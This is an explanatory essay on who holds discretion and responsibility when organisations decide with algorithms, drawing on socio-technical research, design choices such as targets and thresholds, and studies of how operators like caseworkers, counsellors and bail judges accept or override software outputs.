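# Who decides when an organisation uses an algorithm: programmers, end-users, machine outputs and responsibility

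## Who takes part when an organisation decides with an algorithm?

Organisations use software to help decide who receives a loan, a benefit payment, a job interview or a medical treatment. The software runs an algorithm, a procedure that turns data about a case into a result such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. People write some algorithms by hand as rules, while others come from machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from records of past cases. When a person receives the result and then makes the decision, this is called algorithmic decision support. An automated decision is one where the result takes effect without anyone considering the individual case.

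Decision support and automated decision-making often occur together. For example, a council might receive 1,000 benefit claims and use software that compares each claim with other records and flags 100 as suspect. An officer looks at those 100 and decides whether to pay each one, and the council pays the other 900 without anybody reading them. The same program has therefore supported 100 human decisions and produced 900 automated ones.

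Several parties affect what happens to a claim. The council is the deploying organisation. It adopted the system, it arranges the work around it, and its name is on the letter the claimant receives. The designers specified, programmed, trained and configured the software. Many work for a supplier, but not necessarily all. If the council's fraud manager chose the cut-off that produces 100 flags, because one officer can check about 100 claims, that manager was acting as a designer without writing any code. The officer is the operator, who receives the output and acts on it. The claimant is the affected person, who lives with the result and may not know that software was involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, uses much the same categories in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): providers, deployers,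 operators and affected individuals.

That leaves the output, here a mark beside a name. It determines which claims the officer sees and what the officer suspects when opening them, but it is not a person and cannot owe anyone a duty.

### The socio-technical view

Research that began in British coal mines suggests that equipment and the way people organise work around it affect each other. If so, assessing the council's system involves more than checking the accuracy of its flags.

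In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was studying productivity in the newly nationalised coal industry. Output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that the Institute's lead came from Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, who returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. On one new seam the men had formed groups that shared out jobs and shifts among themselves with little supervision, much as miners had done before the machines arrived. Absence was low and productivity high. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining, in which a large workforce advances along one long face of coal, had given each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work. Trist and Bamforth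 (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how that system affected the work group. The regional coal board objected to any mention of the self-organised seam.

Trist called what they had been studying a socio-technical system. It consists of people and equipment, and both the organisation's performance and its workers' satisfaction depend on how well the two fit together. The same machine may perform well or badly depending on how the work is arranged.

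The Institute later checked this. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the tasks and split their pay equally. The single team produced 95% of what the researchers estimated its face could yield, and the divided workforce produced 78%, after allowing for its poorer haulage. Absence was 8.2% in the single team and 20.0% in the divided workforce. Much of the trouble on the divided face was work that one group made for the next, such as coal left unshovelled or props left in the path of the cutting machine, and this took up a quarter of the men's time there. The researchers had only one pair of faces, and they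 took the comparison to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The faces differed in both pay and division of tasks, so nobody can tell from these figures which mattered more.

The same reasoning applies to the council. An officer who has an hour for each claim and access to the claimant's file will probably make different decisions on the same 100 flags than an officer who has four minutes for each and a target for refusals, even though the software is identical.

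Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, treat algorithmic systems in this way, as settings that combine software with people's actions, working practices and institutions. They ask where human judgement survives in such settings and draw their answer from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly in which rules governed nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them considerable power. By analogy, Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that human discretion is concentrated where it remains uncertain how an algorithm's rules apply. A trained model applies the same criteria even when an odd case turns up, so someone has to deal with the case and perhaps retrain the model afterwards. The council's officer has this kind of discretion,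 because a flag marks a claim as suspect without settling whether anything is wrong with it. The essay relies on an analogy and three cases from earlier literature, so it is better evidence of where discretion lies than of how well people use it.

### Dividing up the task

Function allocation is the choice of which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. To make that choice, one first has to split the task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, did so with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can take over any of the four, wholly or in part. A bank's credit score, the council's fraud flag and a fully automatic refusal would typically divide up like this:

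| Stage | Credit score | Fraud flag | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software collects repayment records | Software matches claims with other records | Software |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the risk of default | Software sorts claims into suspect and not suspect | Software |
| Choosing an action | Loan officer grants or declines | Officer pays or refuses each flagged claim | Software |
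| Carrying it out | Bank staff | Council staff | Software stops the payment and sends the letter |

The fraud flag fits least well. The officer still chooses whether to pay or refuse the 100 flagged claims. But the software has already selected which claims a person will read, and its analysis amounts to a choice to pay the other 900. A flag already includes the cut-off that the reader of a score would have to choose.

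Automating the early stages also affects the later ones. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is close to what the Tavistock researchers had found underground. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider an extreme case in which a person learns everything they know about an event through the system and then performs the action it indicates. The person formally chooses the action, but it is much less clear what they contribute to that choice.

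Discussions of law and policy often use different terms, which describe a person's position in relation to the decision. A person is in the loop if the decision cannot take effect until that person acts, as with the council's flagged claims. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can step in. Engineers call this supervisory control, and the council would have it if its software refused every flagged claim after seven days unless the officer intervened. People are out of the loop if nobody takes part in the individual case before the decision takes effect, as with the 900 claims that the council pays without anyone reading them. Someone may still look at such a case afterwards, for instance when a claimant complains about the amount.

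Taking part in a decision does not guarantee influence over it. Douer and Meyer point out that a person may have to base a decision on automated input they cannot independently evaluate. The EDPS likewise rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated so long as a human makes the final choice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without weighing the other available evidence. It proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deploying organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and design the oversight accordingly, though it does not class all decision support as automated decision-making. It is hard to know when reliance has become that heavy, and an organisation cannot tell from the operator's job description.

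### Human decisions around the software

People make many choices before the operator makes the last one. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, sorts these earlier choices into three groups: which decisions to support with an algorithm, what process to use to produce the output, and how to use the results.

Meyer takes four grounds for deciding whether to use an algorithm from earlier work on function allocation. The law may reserve a task for people. Either humans or machines may do the task better. Costs may favour one side, as they do in lending, where an algorithm can process thousands of applications an hour and a careful human needs several minutes for each. And the people involved may have needs or feelings that count, such as the public's distrust of decisions made by computer. These grounds can conflict. Meyer asks how much speed an organisation should give up so that a person sees every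 application, but does not set an amount, which is reasonable because the answer depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does and who suffers it.

Once the council has decided to screen its claims, the designers choose the data, the period it covers and the method of analysis used to produce the flags. The council can then let a flag trigger a refusal directly, perhaps with someone supervising, or pass it to the officer as information. Meyer argues that an officer who receives the flag as information must also have access to something else to contribute meaningfully, since an officer who sees only the flag can only agree with it or guess.

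The three groups overlap in practice. The council's plans for using the flags will influence whether it buys the system, and the quality of the flags should influence how it uses them. Meyer acknowledges that older systems built from experts' rules also required a series of human choices. But the results of machine learning are often impossible to understand intuitively, so the people involved at later stages have to take more on trust. There is little research on how organisations manage this process. Meyer cites a review that identified 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, published between 2010 and 2021, of which nine dealt with the costs of implementing a system.

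### Four senses of responsibility

If the officer refuses a flagged claim and the claimant was entitled to the money, the question of who is responsible is really at least four questions. Douer and Meyer distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as the officer's duty to examine each flagged claim before deciding it. Causal responsibility is the extent to which someone's actions contributed to the outcome. If the officer refuses whatever the software flags, the people who designed the flag contributed more to a wrongful refusal than the officer did. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who must answer for the outcome under the law. For example, the council may have to pay the claimant what it withheld. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. The claimant could fairly blame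 a fraud manager who knew the flags were unreliable and did not tell the officer.

A person can have a lot of responsibility in one sense and very little in another. Douer and Meyer are mainly concerned with operators whose duties exceed their actual effect on outcomes, for which they give three reasons. The operator may lack authority, as when the officer needs a manager's signature to pay a flagged claim but not to refuse one. The system may be too opaque for the operator to use their authority. Or the operator may be free to overrule anything but, because of how the software performs and what the cases are like, have little effect on how often outcomes are good or bad. They warn that in each situation the law may hold the operator fully responsible for harm the operator could barely affect.

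They propose measuring the operator's real contribution, because both psychologists and lawyers treat causal responsibility as a major condition for blame. But relying too heavily on this measure could excuse an operator who is to blame for contributing so little. An officer who had the file, the time and the authority, but refused all 100 claims without reading them, added almost nothing to the outcomes, and a claimant would blame the officer for exactly that.

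## What do designers and programmers settle before any case arrives?

Before the council's officer opens the first flagged claim, other people have decided that software will screen the claims, which past cases it will learn from, what it will predict and how suspicious a claim must look to be flagged. The officer is unlikely to know what they chose. Meyer notes that analysts often leave such choices unstated, even though they can change the results.

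### Whether to automate

Meyer's four grounds for this choice (law, quality, cost and people's needs or feelings) come from Price (1985), who proposed them as rules for function allocation. Under the quality rule, known as "balance of value", a task goes to the person or machine that does it better.

That rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the council is choosing between a program alone and a program with an officer, rather than between a program and an officer. Meyer reports that studies have fairly consistently found that a person with a decision aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone. Giving the aid to people who know little about the task can produce worse decisions than automating it, while experts gain little from the aid. If the council's software is better than its officer at spotting fraud, adding the officer may therefore not make the decisions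 more accurate. The council would then need another reason to involve the officer, such as a legal duty or claimants' wish to have a person consider their case.

Those wishes are hard to predict. In some experiments, people have avoided advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, and in others they have done the opposite. Price's rules also have no weights, so the council's managers, and perhaps an outside supplier, have to decide how much each rule counts.

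### Which data, and from when

The council's model learns to detect fraud from records of past claims. The designers decide how far back to go, which areas to include, which unusual cases to discard and whether to merge detailed categories, such as occupations, into broader ones. Records from the past year reflect the current benefit rules but may contain few frauds, while ten years of records contain more, some of them committed under rules that no longer exist. Either way, the records show only the frauds that somebody found. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the model will associate that neighbourhood with fraud.

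Data that was a sensible choice at first can also become unsuitable later. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's Google searches, did quite well initially but later greatly overestimated the number of cases. The period the data covers matters in simpler calculations too, such as those in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used annual income records to look for welfare debts.

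### What the model predicts

The council wants to find fraud, but its model can only predict something in the records, such as whether an officer refused a claim as fraudulent. The thing a model predicts is called its target. If the target differs from what the organisation cares about, the model can cause harm even when its predictions are accurate.

The best-known example is software that helped select American patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Its designers used the future cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores than their health warranted. The software could predict cost well and still direct help away from people who needed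 it.

The choice of target can also determine what counts as a mistake. Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, studied two systems that a large French telecommunications company developed in 2016 and 2017. The company received more than 100,000 CVs a year, and one of the systems scored CVs against job advertisements. To test it, a data scientist compared the 20 CVs it ranked highest for a job with the 20 that recruiters picked, and found 84% agreement. Under this test, any disagreement with recruiters counts as an error, even if the software found a good candidate whom recruiters habitually overlook.

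The company's other system suggested training courses to employees. Its data scientists wanted to know which courses people had liked, but few had left ratings. They assumed that anyone who spent less than five minutes on a course disliked it, and that anyone who logged in several times was satisfied. These assumptions may usually have been right, but an employee might also leave because the telephone rang, or return because the course was confusing.

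### Which method

Competent people may reach different answers to the same question from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Meyer describes, gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, and about two-thirds of them found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. In a similar exercise with brain scans, no two of 70 teams analysed the data in the same way, and their results varied widely.

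Nobody knew the correct answers to the research questions these teams were studying. The council is in a somewhat better position, because it can test a model on past claims that the designers set aside and reject it if it performs badly. But two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, and a test of overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Meyer warns that analysts may also keep adjusting an analysis until it gives the result they expect.

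The method also affects how well anyone can check the system later. *The Lifecycle of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) describes a choice between transparent algorithms and opaque ones that keep learning from new data. An opaque model can handle more variables and needs less reconfiguring when circumstances change, but even its creators may be unable to explain a result. Marabelli and colleagues think the choice should depend on the setting. An employer may have to show a court that its software did not discriminate against a rejected candidate, but a firm that uses software to order supplies can usually tolerate more opacity.

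Human resources (HR) staff at the French company insisted on methods that they could explain to employees and recruiters. That was one reason the CV system simply compared how often words appeared in a CV and in the job advertisement. Coron and Porcher note that such simple methods can perform somewhat less well, and that it is unclear whether understanding the method helped anyone make better decisions.

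### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the council's model gives each claim a probability of fraud. Someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the software flags the claim. The software can mistakenly flag an honest claim (a false positive) or let a fraudulent one through (a false negative). Let C_FP be the harm done by a wrongful flag, C_FN the harm done by a missed fraud, and p the probability that a claim is fraudulent.

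Flagging the claim carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the claim is honest with probability 1 − p. Letting it through carries an expected harm of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the less harmful option when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and 0.2 if a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful flag.

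Suppose a threshold of 0.5 produces the council's 100 flags and raising it to 0.8 would leave only 40. Suppose also that 34 of the 60 claims no longer flagged are fraudulent and 26 are honest. A council that considers a missed fraud and a wrongful flag equally bad should keep the lower threshold, because the higher one would miss 34 more frauds to spare 26 honest claimants. A council that considers a wrongful flag four times as bad should raise it, because sparing those 26 people matters as much to it as catching 104 frauds would. The two councils could use the same model with the same probabilities, and more data would not settle their disagreement about how to weigh an honest claimant's delay, worry and possible loss against public money.

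The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 really are fraudulent. It also treats all wrongful flags as equally harmful, although a week's delay does more damage to someone without savings. The harm of a wrongful flag also depends on what the officer does next. The claimant loses some time if the officer reliably recognises honest claims, but loses the benefit if the officer refuses whatever the software flags. The designers therefore have to predict the officer's behaviour to choose a sensible threshold.

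Many organisations probably never have this discussion. The council's fraud manager chose the cut-off because one officer can check about 100 claims. In this example that happens to put the threshold at 0.5, so the council is acting as though the two mistakes were equally bad. With a second officer, it could lower the threshold to 0.3 and check another 100 claims. It would then be acting as though a wrongful flag were less than half as bad as a missed fraud (0.3/0.7, or about 0.43), even if nobody there had changed their mind about how to treat claimants.

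The designers must also decide how to show the result, for example as a bare flag, a probability or a list of reasons, and their choice affects what the officer notices.

### Turning rules into code

Many benefit systems apply rules that programmers have written from legislation, rather than learning from past cases. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) found that programmers in Colorado still had a good deal to decide. State programmers entered the rules for several benefits into tables, and a private company, EDS, built the software that applied them.

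Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One applied income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law, and so denied patients with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Another stopped food aid to people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Other errors gave food aid to students who worked too few hours to qualify. Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and payments in the hundreds of thousands.

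Officially, this was decision support, in which the software recommended a decision and a caseworker issued it. Caseworkers noticed errors but could not change the rules, so they entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The rule about cancer patients remained in place for two years, despite newspaper reports about it.

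Citron's count of incorrect rules relies on the state's own notes of its corrections, so it leaves out any that nobody found. Programmers also may not have caused every error in Colorado's benefits offices. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food aid. It also describes county workers who might have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copy data by hand between screens. Citron regards Colorado as a worst case, but suspects that less dramatic distortions elsewhere are more likely to stay hidden.

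Citron gives several reasons why a programmer might change a rule without meaning to. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, so a vague legal phrase has to become more definite. Programmers rarely know benefits law well, and they may prefer questions with a yes or no answer. For instance, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food aid, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Citron presents this as a risk, not as something that happened, but *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) finds that programmers did introduce wrong benefit rules, more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose.

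An omission can even prevent a case from arriving. In 2005, Florida required people to apply for benefits through an online form with a fixed menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Caseworkers could not correct this because people had no other way to apply. The state agreed to change the form after a lawsuit.

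Some agencies now hope to avoid writing out the rules. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, mention a state agency that claimed its AI system for benefits had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Colorado's errors were at least in tables that someone could compare with the law. If a system has inferred its rules, officials may have to find the errors by testing it on many cases.

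### Where the discretion went

Colorado's programmers had gained a power that caseworkers used to hold. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced a similar change at the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. Its officials once had wide discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applied to each person, and they did not always use it well. They might give a woman a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

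The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided applications by itself, and a person considered a case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decided what a vague term would mean and how one system would use another's data. They could also get the law wrong, and an administrative court rejected the way they had coded the rules on travel expenses. A mistake in the code affects every student to whom the rule applies, while a caseworker's misreading affects only that caseworker's cases.

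Programmers were not responsible for the whole change. Bovens and Zouridis also describe Dutch speeding fines, which a prosecutor could once reduce if a road sign had been missing. This ended with a new system in 1990, because the law no longer allowed the exception. Caseworkers did not always lose their discretion, either. *Automated Discretion*, a 2020 paper by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that frontline staff had kept some freedom to interpret rules, and that the computer systems hid this freedom rather than removing it. Colorado's caseworkers, who used fictitious data, fit that description. Zouridis and colleagues limit their own argument to large agencies that make routine decisions, and make no claim about schools, social work or courts.

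### Do programmers only carry out orders?

A programmer might reply that the discretion belongs to the people who give the instructions, because managers set the goals, lawyers approve the data and somebody senior signs off the system.

This was partly true at the French company. The data scientists wanted to include variables such as gender so that they could detect and correct bias in the data, but the lawyers wanted to leave gender out to avoid discrimination. HR staff sided with the lawyers, partly because they feared lawsuits, and the data scientists had to work without gender data. The data scientists may have had the better argument about fairness. Meyer cites research on American college admissions which found that including race in an algorithm can make admissions fairer and more efficient.

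But the data scientists had decided on their own initiative to propose treating five minutes on a course as a sign of dislike, to fill a gap in the data. When people questioned the quality of the systems' results, the data scientists argued that users were responsible because they were free to ignore a recommendation. Coron and Porcher found that each group generally preferred to pass accountability to someone else. Their evidence comes from one company and includes interviews with only two data scientists. However, one of the researchers worked there and led the training project, which gave her access to more than 230 internal documents.

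Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, found a different balance of power in Dutch public bodies. The department that wants a system is formally the client and makes the final decisions, while the developers are its suppliers. In practice, the client often does not know what is technically possible or cannot state clearly what it needs. One head of a data science team told Nouws that "we have to educate our client". The developers refine the question with the client at the start, and can reshape it to suit what they are able to build. They end up making many of the choices about values.

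The people who might have restrained the developers had less influence than the lawyers at the French company. Privacy, legal and security staff often joined late and had no control over the budget. Politicians showed little interest until a scandal made a system newsworthy. A legal adviser who had to answer the questions in an ethics assessment felt they lacked the authority to do it. At other Dutch agencies, Zouridis and colleagues describe teams of engineers who continually propose small changes to the software. Managers have the final say on these changes, but Zouridis and colleagues think the engineers' discretion has grown since 2000.

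So the objection holds for some choices but is weak for others. Managers and lawyers can decide whether to build a system and which data it may use, leaving a programmer who follows their instructions little discretion over either choice. But an instruction to "flag suspicious claims" does not specify a target, a method or a threshold. If a programmer sets the threshold at 0.5 because that is the software's default, the council's fraud manager may approve it as a technical setting, while the programmer assumes that it reflects the manager's policy. In that case, neither has weighed the harm of a wrongful flag against that of a missed fraud. Lawyers generally do not count such design work as human involvement in an individual decision, so for each flagged claim, only the officer's involvement could count.

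## What do end-users do with the machine's output?

The council's officer can accept a flag, reject it, or treat it as one piece of evidence among several. Organisations that keep a person in the process usually hope for the last. Experiments and agency records show that people do all three. Their choice depends on the task, what else they know about the case, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

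### Trusting the software too much or too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two mistakes that automation bias can produce. An official makes an error of omission when they overlook a forged payslip because the software raised no flag. Refusing a claim because the software flagged a mismatch, even though a letter in the file explains it, is an error of commission.

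*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) counts reliance on a decision aid as bias only where it exceeds what the aid's reliability justifies. If an officer accepts 95 of 100 flags, the officer may be careless, or those 95 flags may be correct. Telling which is true requires independent evidence of the right answers, and many workplaces have none.

People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. One task was to predict MBA students' performance from admissions data. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

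Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found nearly the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results can be reconciled, since Dietvorst's participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing it err, while Logg's generally had not seen it err. The preference for the algorithm was also weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting. An officer who has years of experience and has already seen some obviously wrong flags is therefore more likely to be averse to the algorithm than a new recruit.

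How end-users treat the output also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, which means establishing a fact, such as whether an engine has failed or a patient is ill. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do, where any forecaster will often be wrong. The council's task is closer to diagnosis, because fraud has either happened or not.

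Time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that the AI's advice influenced final judgements more when participants were short of time. The researchers attribute part of this influence to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. Participants who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less, which protected them from bad advice but could also lead them to neglect good advice. Reliance also rose with confidence, so pathologists who felt certain had not necessarily judged independently.

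A person may also follow advice about some people and reject it about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports their three experiments in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 participants, found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination.

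Some court records fit the second experiment better than the third. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That pattern can widen a racial gap even if the ratings are fair.

### How often operators override

Polish job centres provide the best-known example of operators who almost never disagreed with a computer. In 2014 the employment service began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were assigned to the third profile, which in practice offered very little, and they could not appeal. A counsellor interviewed each person and filled in a 24-item computer questionnaire. The software then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change.

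In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so most of those who did must have done so very rarely.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to abolish the system, mentions an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Counsellors went along with the profiles mainly because they lacked time to consider each decision in detail, so their acceptance does not show that the profiles were nearly always right. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes at most. Counsellors also feared trouble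 with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. To change a profile, they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes.

The figure of 0.58% also leaves out much of what the counsellors contributed. They asked open questions, hid the list of permitted answers from the unemployed person, and chose the answer that seemed to fit. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but did not include homelessness. For homeless clients, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the main problem, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. These choices affected the score before there was a profile to override. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff who criticised the algorithm and worked around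 it without openly correcting it, as Colorado's caseworkers had done with their fictitious data. An override rate can therefore be very low even where operators have considerable influence.

Clinicians often leave decision support unused. Meyer cites a review of clinical settings in which they used it, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where it was available. Such figures measure how much people use a system, but not whether they use it on the right occasions.

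### Whether operators catch errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, in the United States, made it possible to check that. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they had a tool that scored the children's risk in each report from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by treating a family's history as zero. Most of the resulting scoring errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

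The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its arrival, but afterwards their choices matched the risk scores more closely. They also used their own judgement. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed something in the call or the records that the faulty score did not reflect.

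The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that the workers were right. The results of the investigations are better evidence that the workers had recognised real need. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated referrals whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated such referrals noticeably less often only among the highest displayed scores. When a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers investigated 66% of the referrals with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake, so they detected some false alarms but still investigated most of the wrongly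 labelled families. A worker may also find an unnecessary investigation easier to defend than a missed case of abuse, though the study did not test this.

These workers did much better than the Polish override rate would suggest. As a possible explanation, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still see the original records, had time to look at them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The last advantage may be lost as new staff replace them. The study analysed past events rather than a planned experiment, so it cannot separate the effects of these conditions.

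### Whether overrides improve decisions

Bail judges in a large American city overrode their software far more often, and mostly with poor results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The software recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

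By law, these judges had one aim when deciding on release, which was to limit misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But a judge who detains more people will tend to see less misconduct, so comparing raw misconduct rates would reward strictness rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

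Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 20% of those released commit misconduct. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have produced a misconduct rate of 18%, the judge's discretion has added two percentage points.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. To get around this, the researchers relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everybody below a certain risk score, the behaviour of those defendants shows how risky the whole group is. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges.

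On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm were similar to their colleagues in demographics, years of experience and how often they overrode it, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the software's risk score in much the same way.

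The better judges differed from the others in using information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others did to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Judges in this city have little chance to learn about a defendant, because they usually decide bail from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The result might be different for an operator with an hour and a full file.

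Angelova and colleagues summarise similar research from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. But doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew when an exception made sense.

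The most systematic comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In line with the research that Meyer cites, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better performer when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. These experiments tested earlier systems, and AI has since improved a great deal. If the pattern still holds, the software now gives better results, but there are fewer tasks where adding an operator makes those results more accurate.

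### What an operator needs to know

Even a perceptive officer can make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose the council lets its officer review all 1,000 claims, with the software's recommendation to pay or refuse beside each one. The software is right on 900 of them. The officer overrides it 60 times, correcting 25 errors and introducing 35 new ones, so only 890 of the final decisions are right.

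| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 865 | 35 | 900 |
| Software wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The final number of correct decisions is 865 + 25, or 890, which is ten fewer than the software would have achieved alone.

This officer is quite good at spotting errors. Overriding 60 claims at random would, on average, correct six errors and spoil 54 correct verdicts, leaving 852 correct decisions. The officer overrode 25% of the software's errors and only 3.9% of its correct verdicts, so an error was more than six times as likely to be overridden. But there were nine correct verdicts for every error, so the officer's overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected.

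When there are two possible decisions and all mistakes count equally, an override helps only if the software is more likely wrong than right about that claim. If the software is right with probability a, the evidence prompting the override must occur more than a/(1 − a) times as often when the software is wrong as when it is right. That threshold is nine times for software that is 90% accurate and 99 times for software that is 99% accurate. A vague feeling that something is odd will rarely be evidence that strong, but a court document proving that the software confused two people with the same name easily could be.

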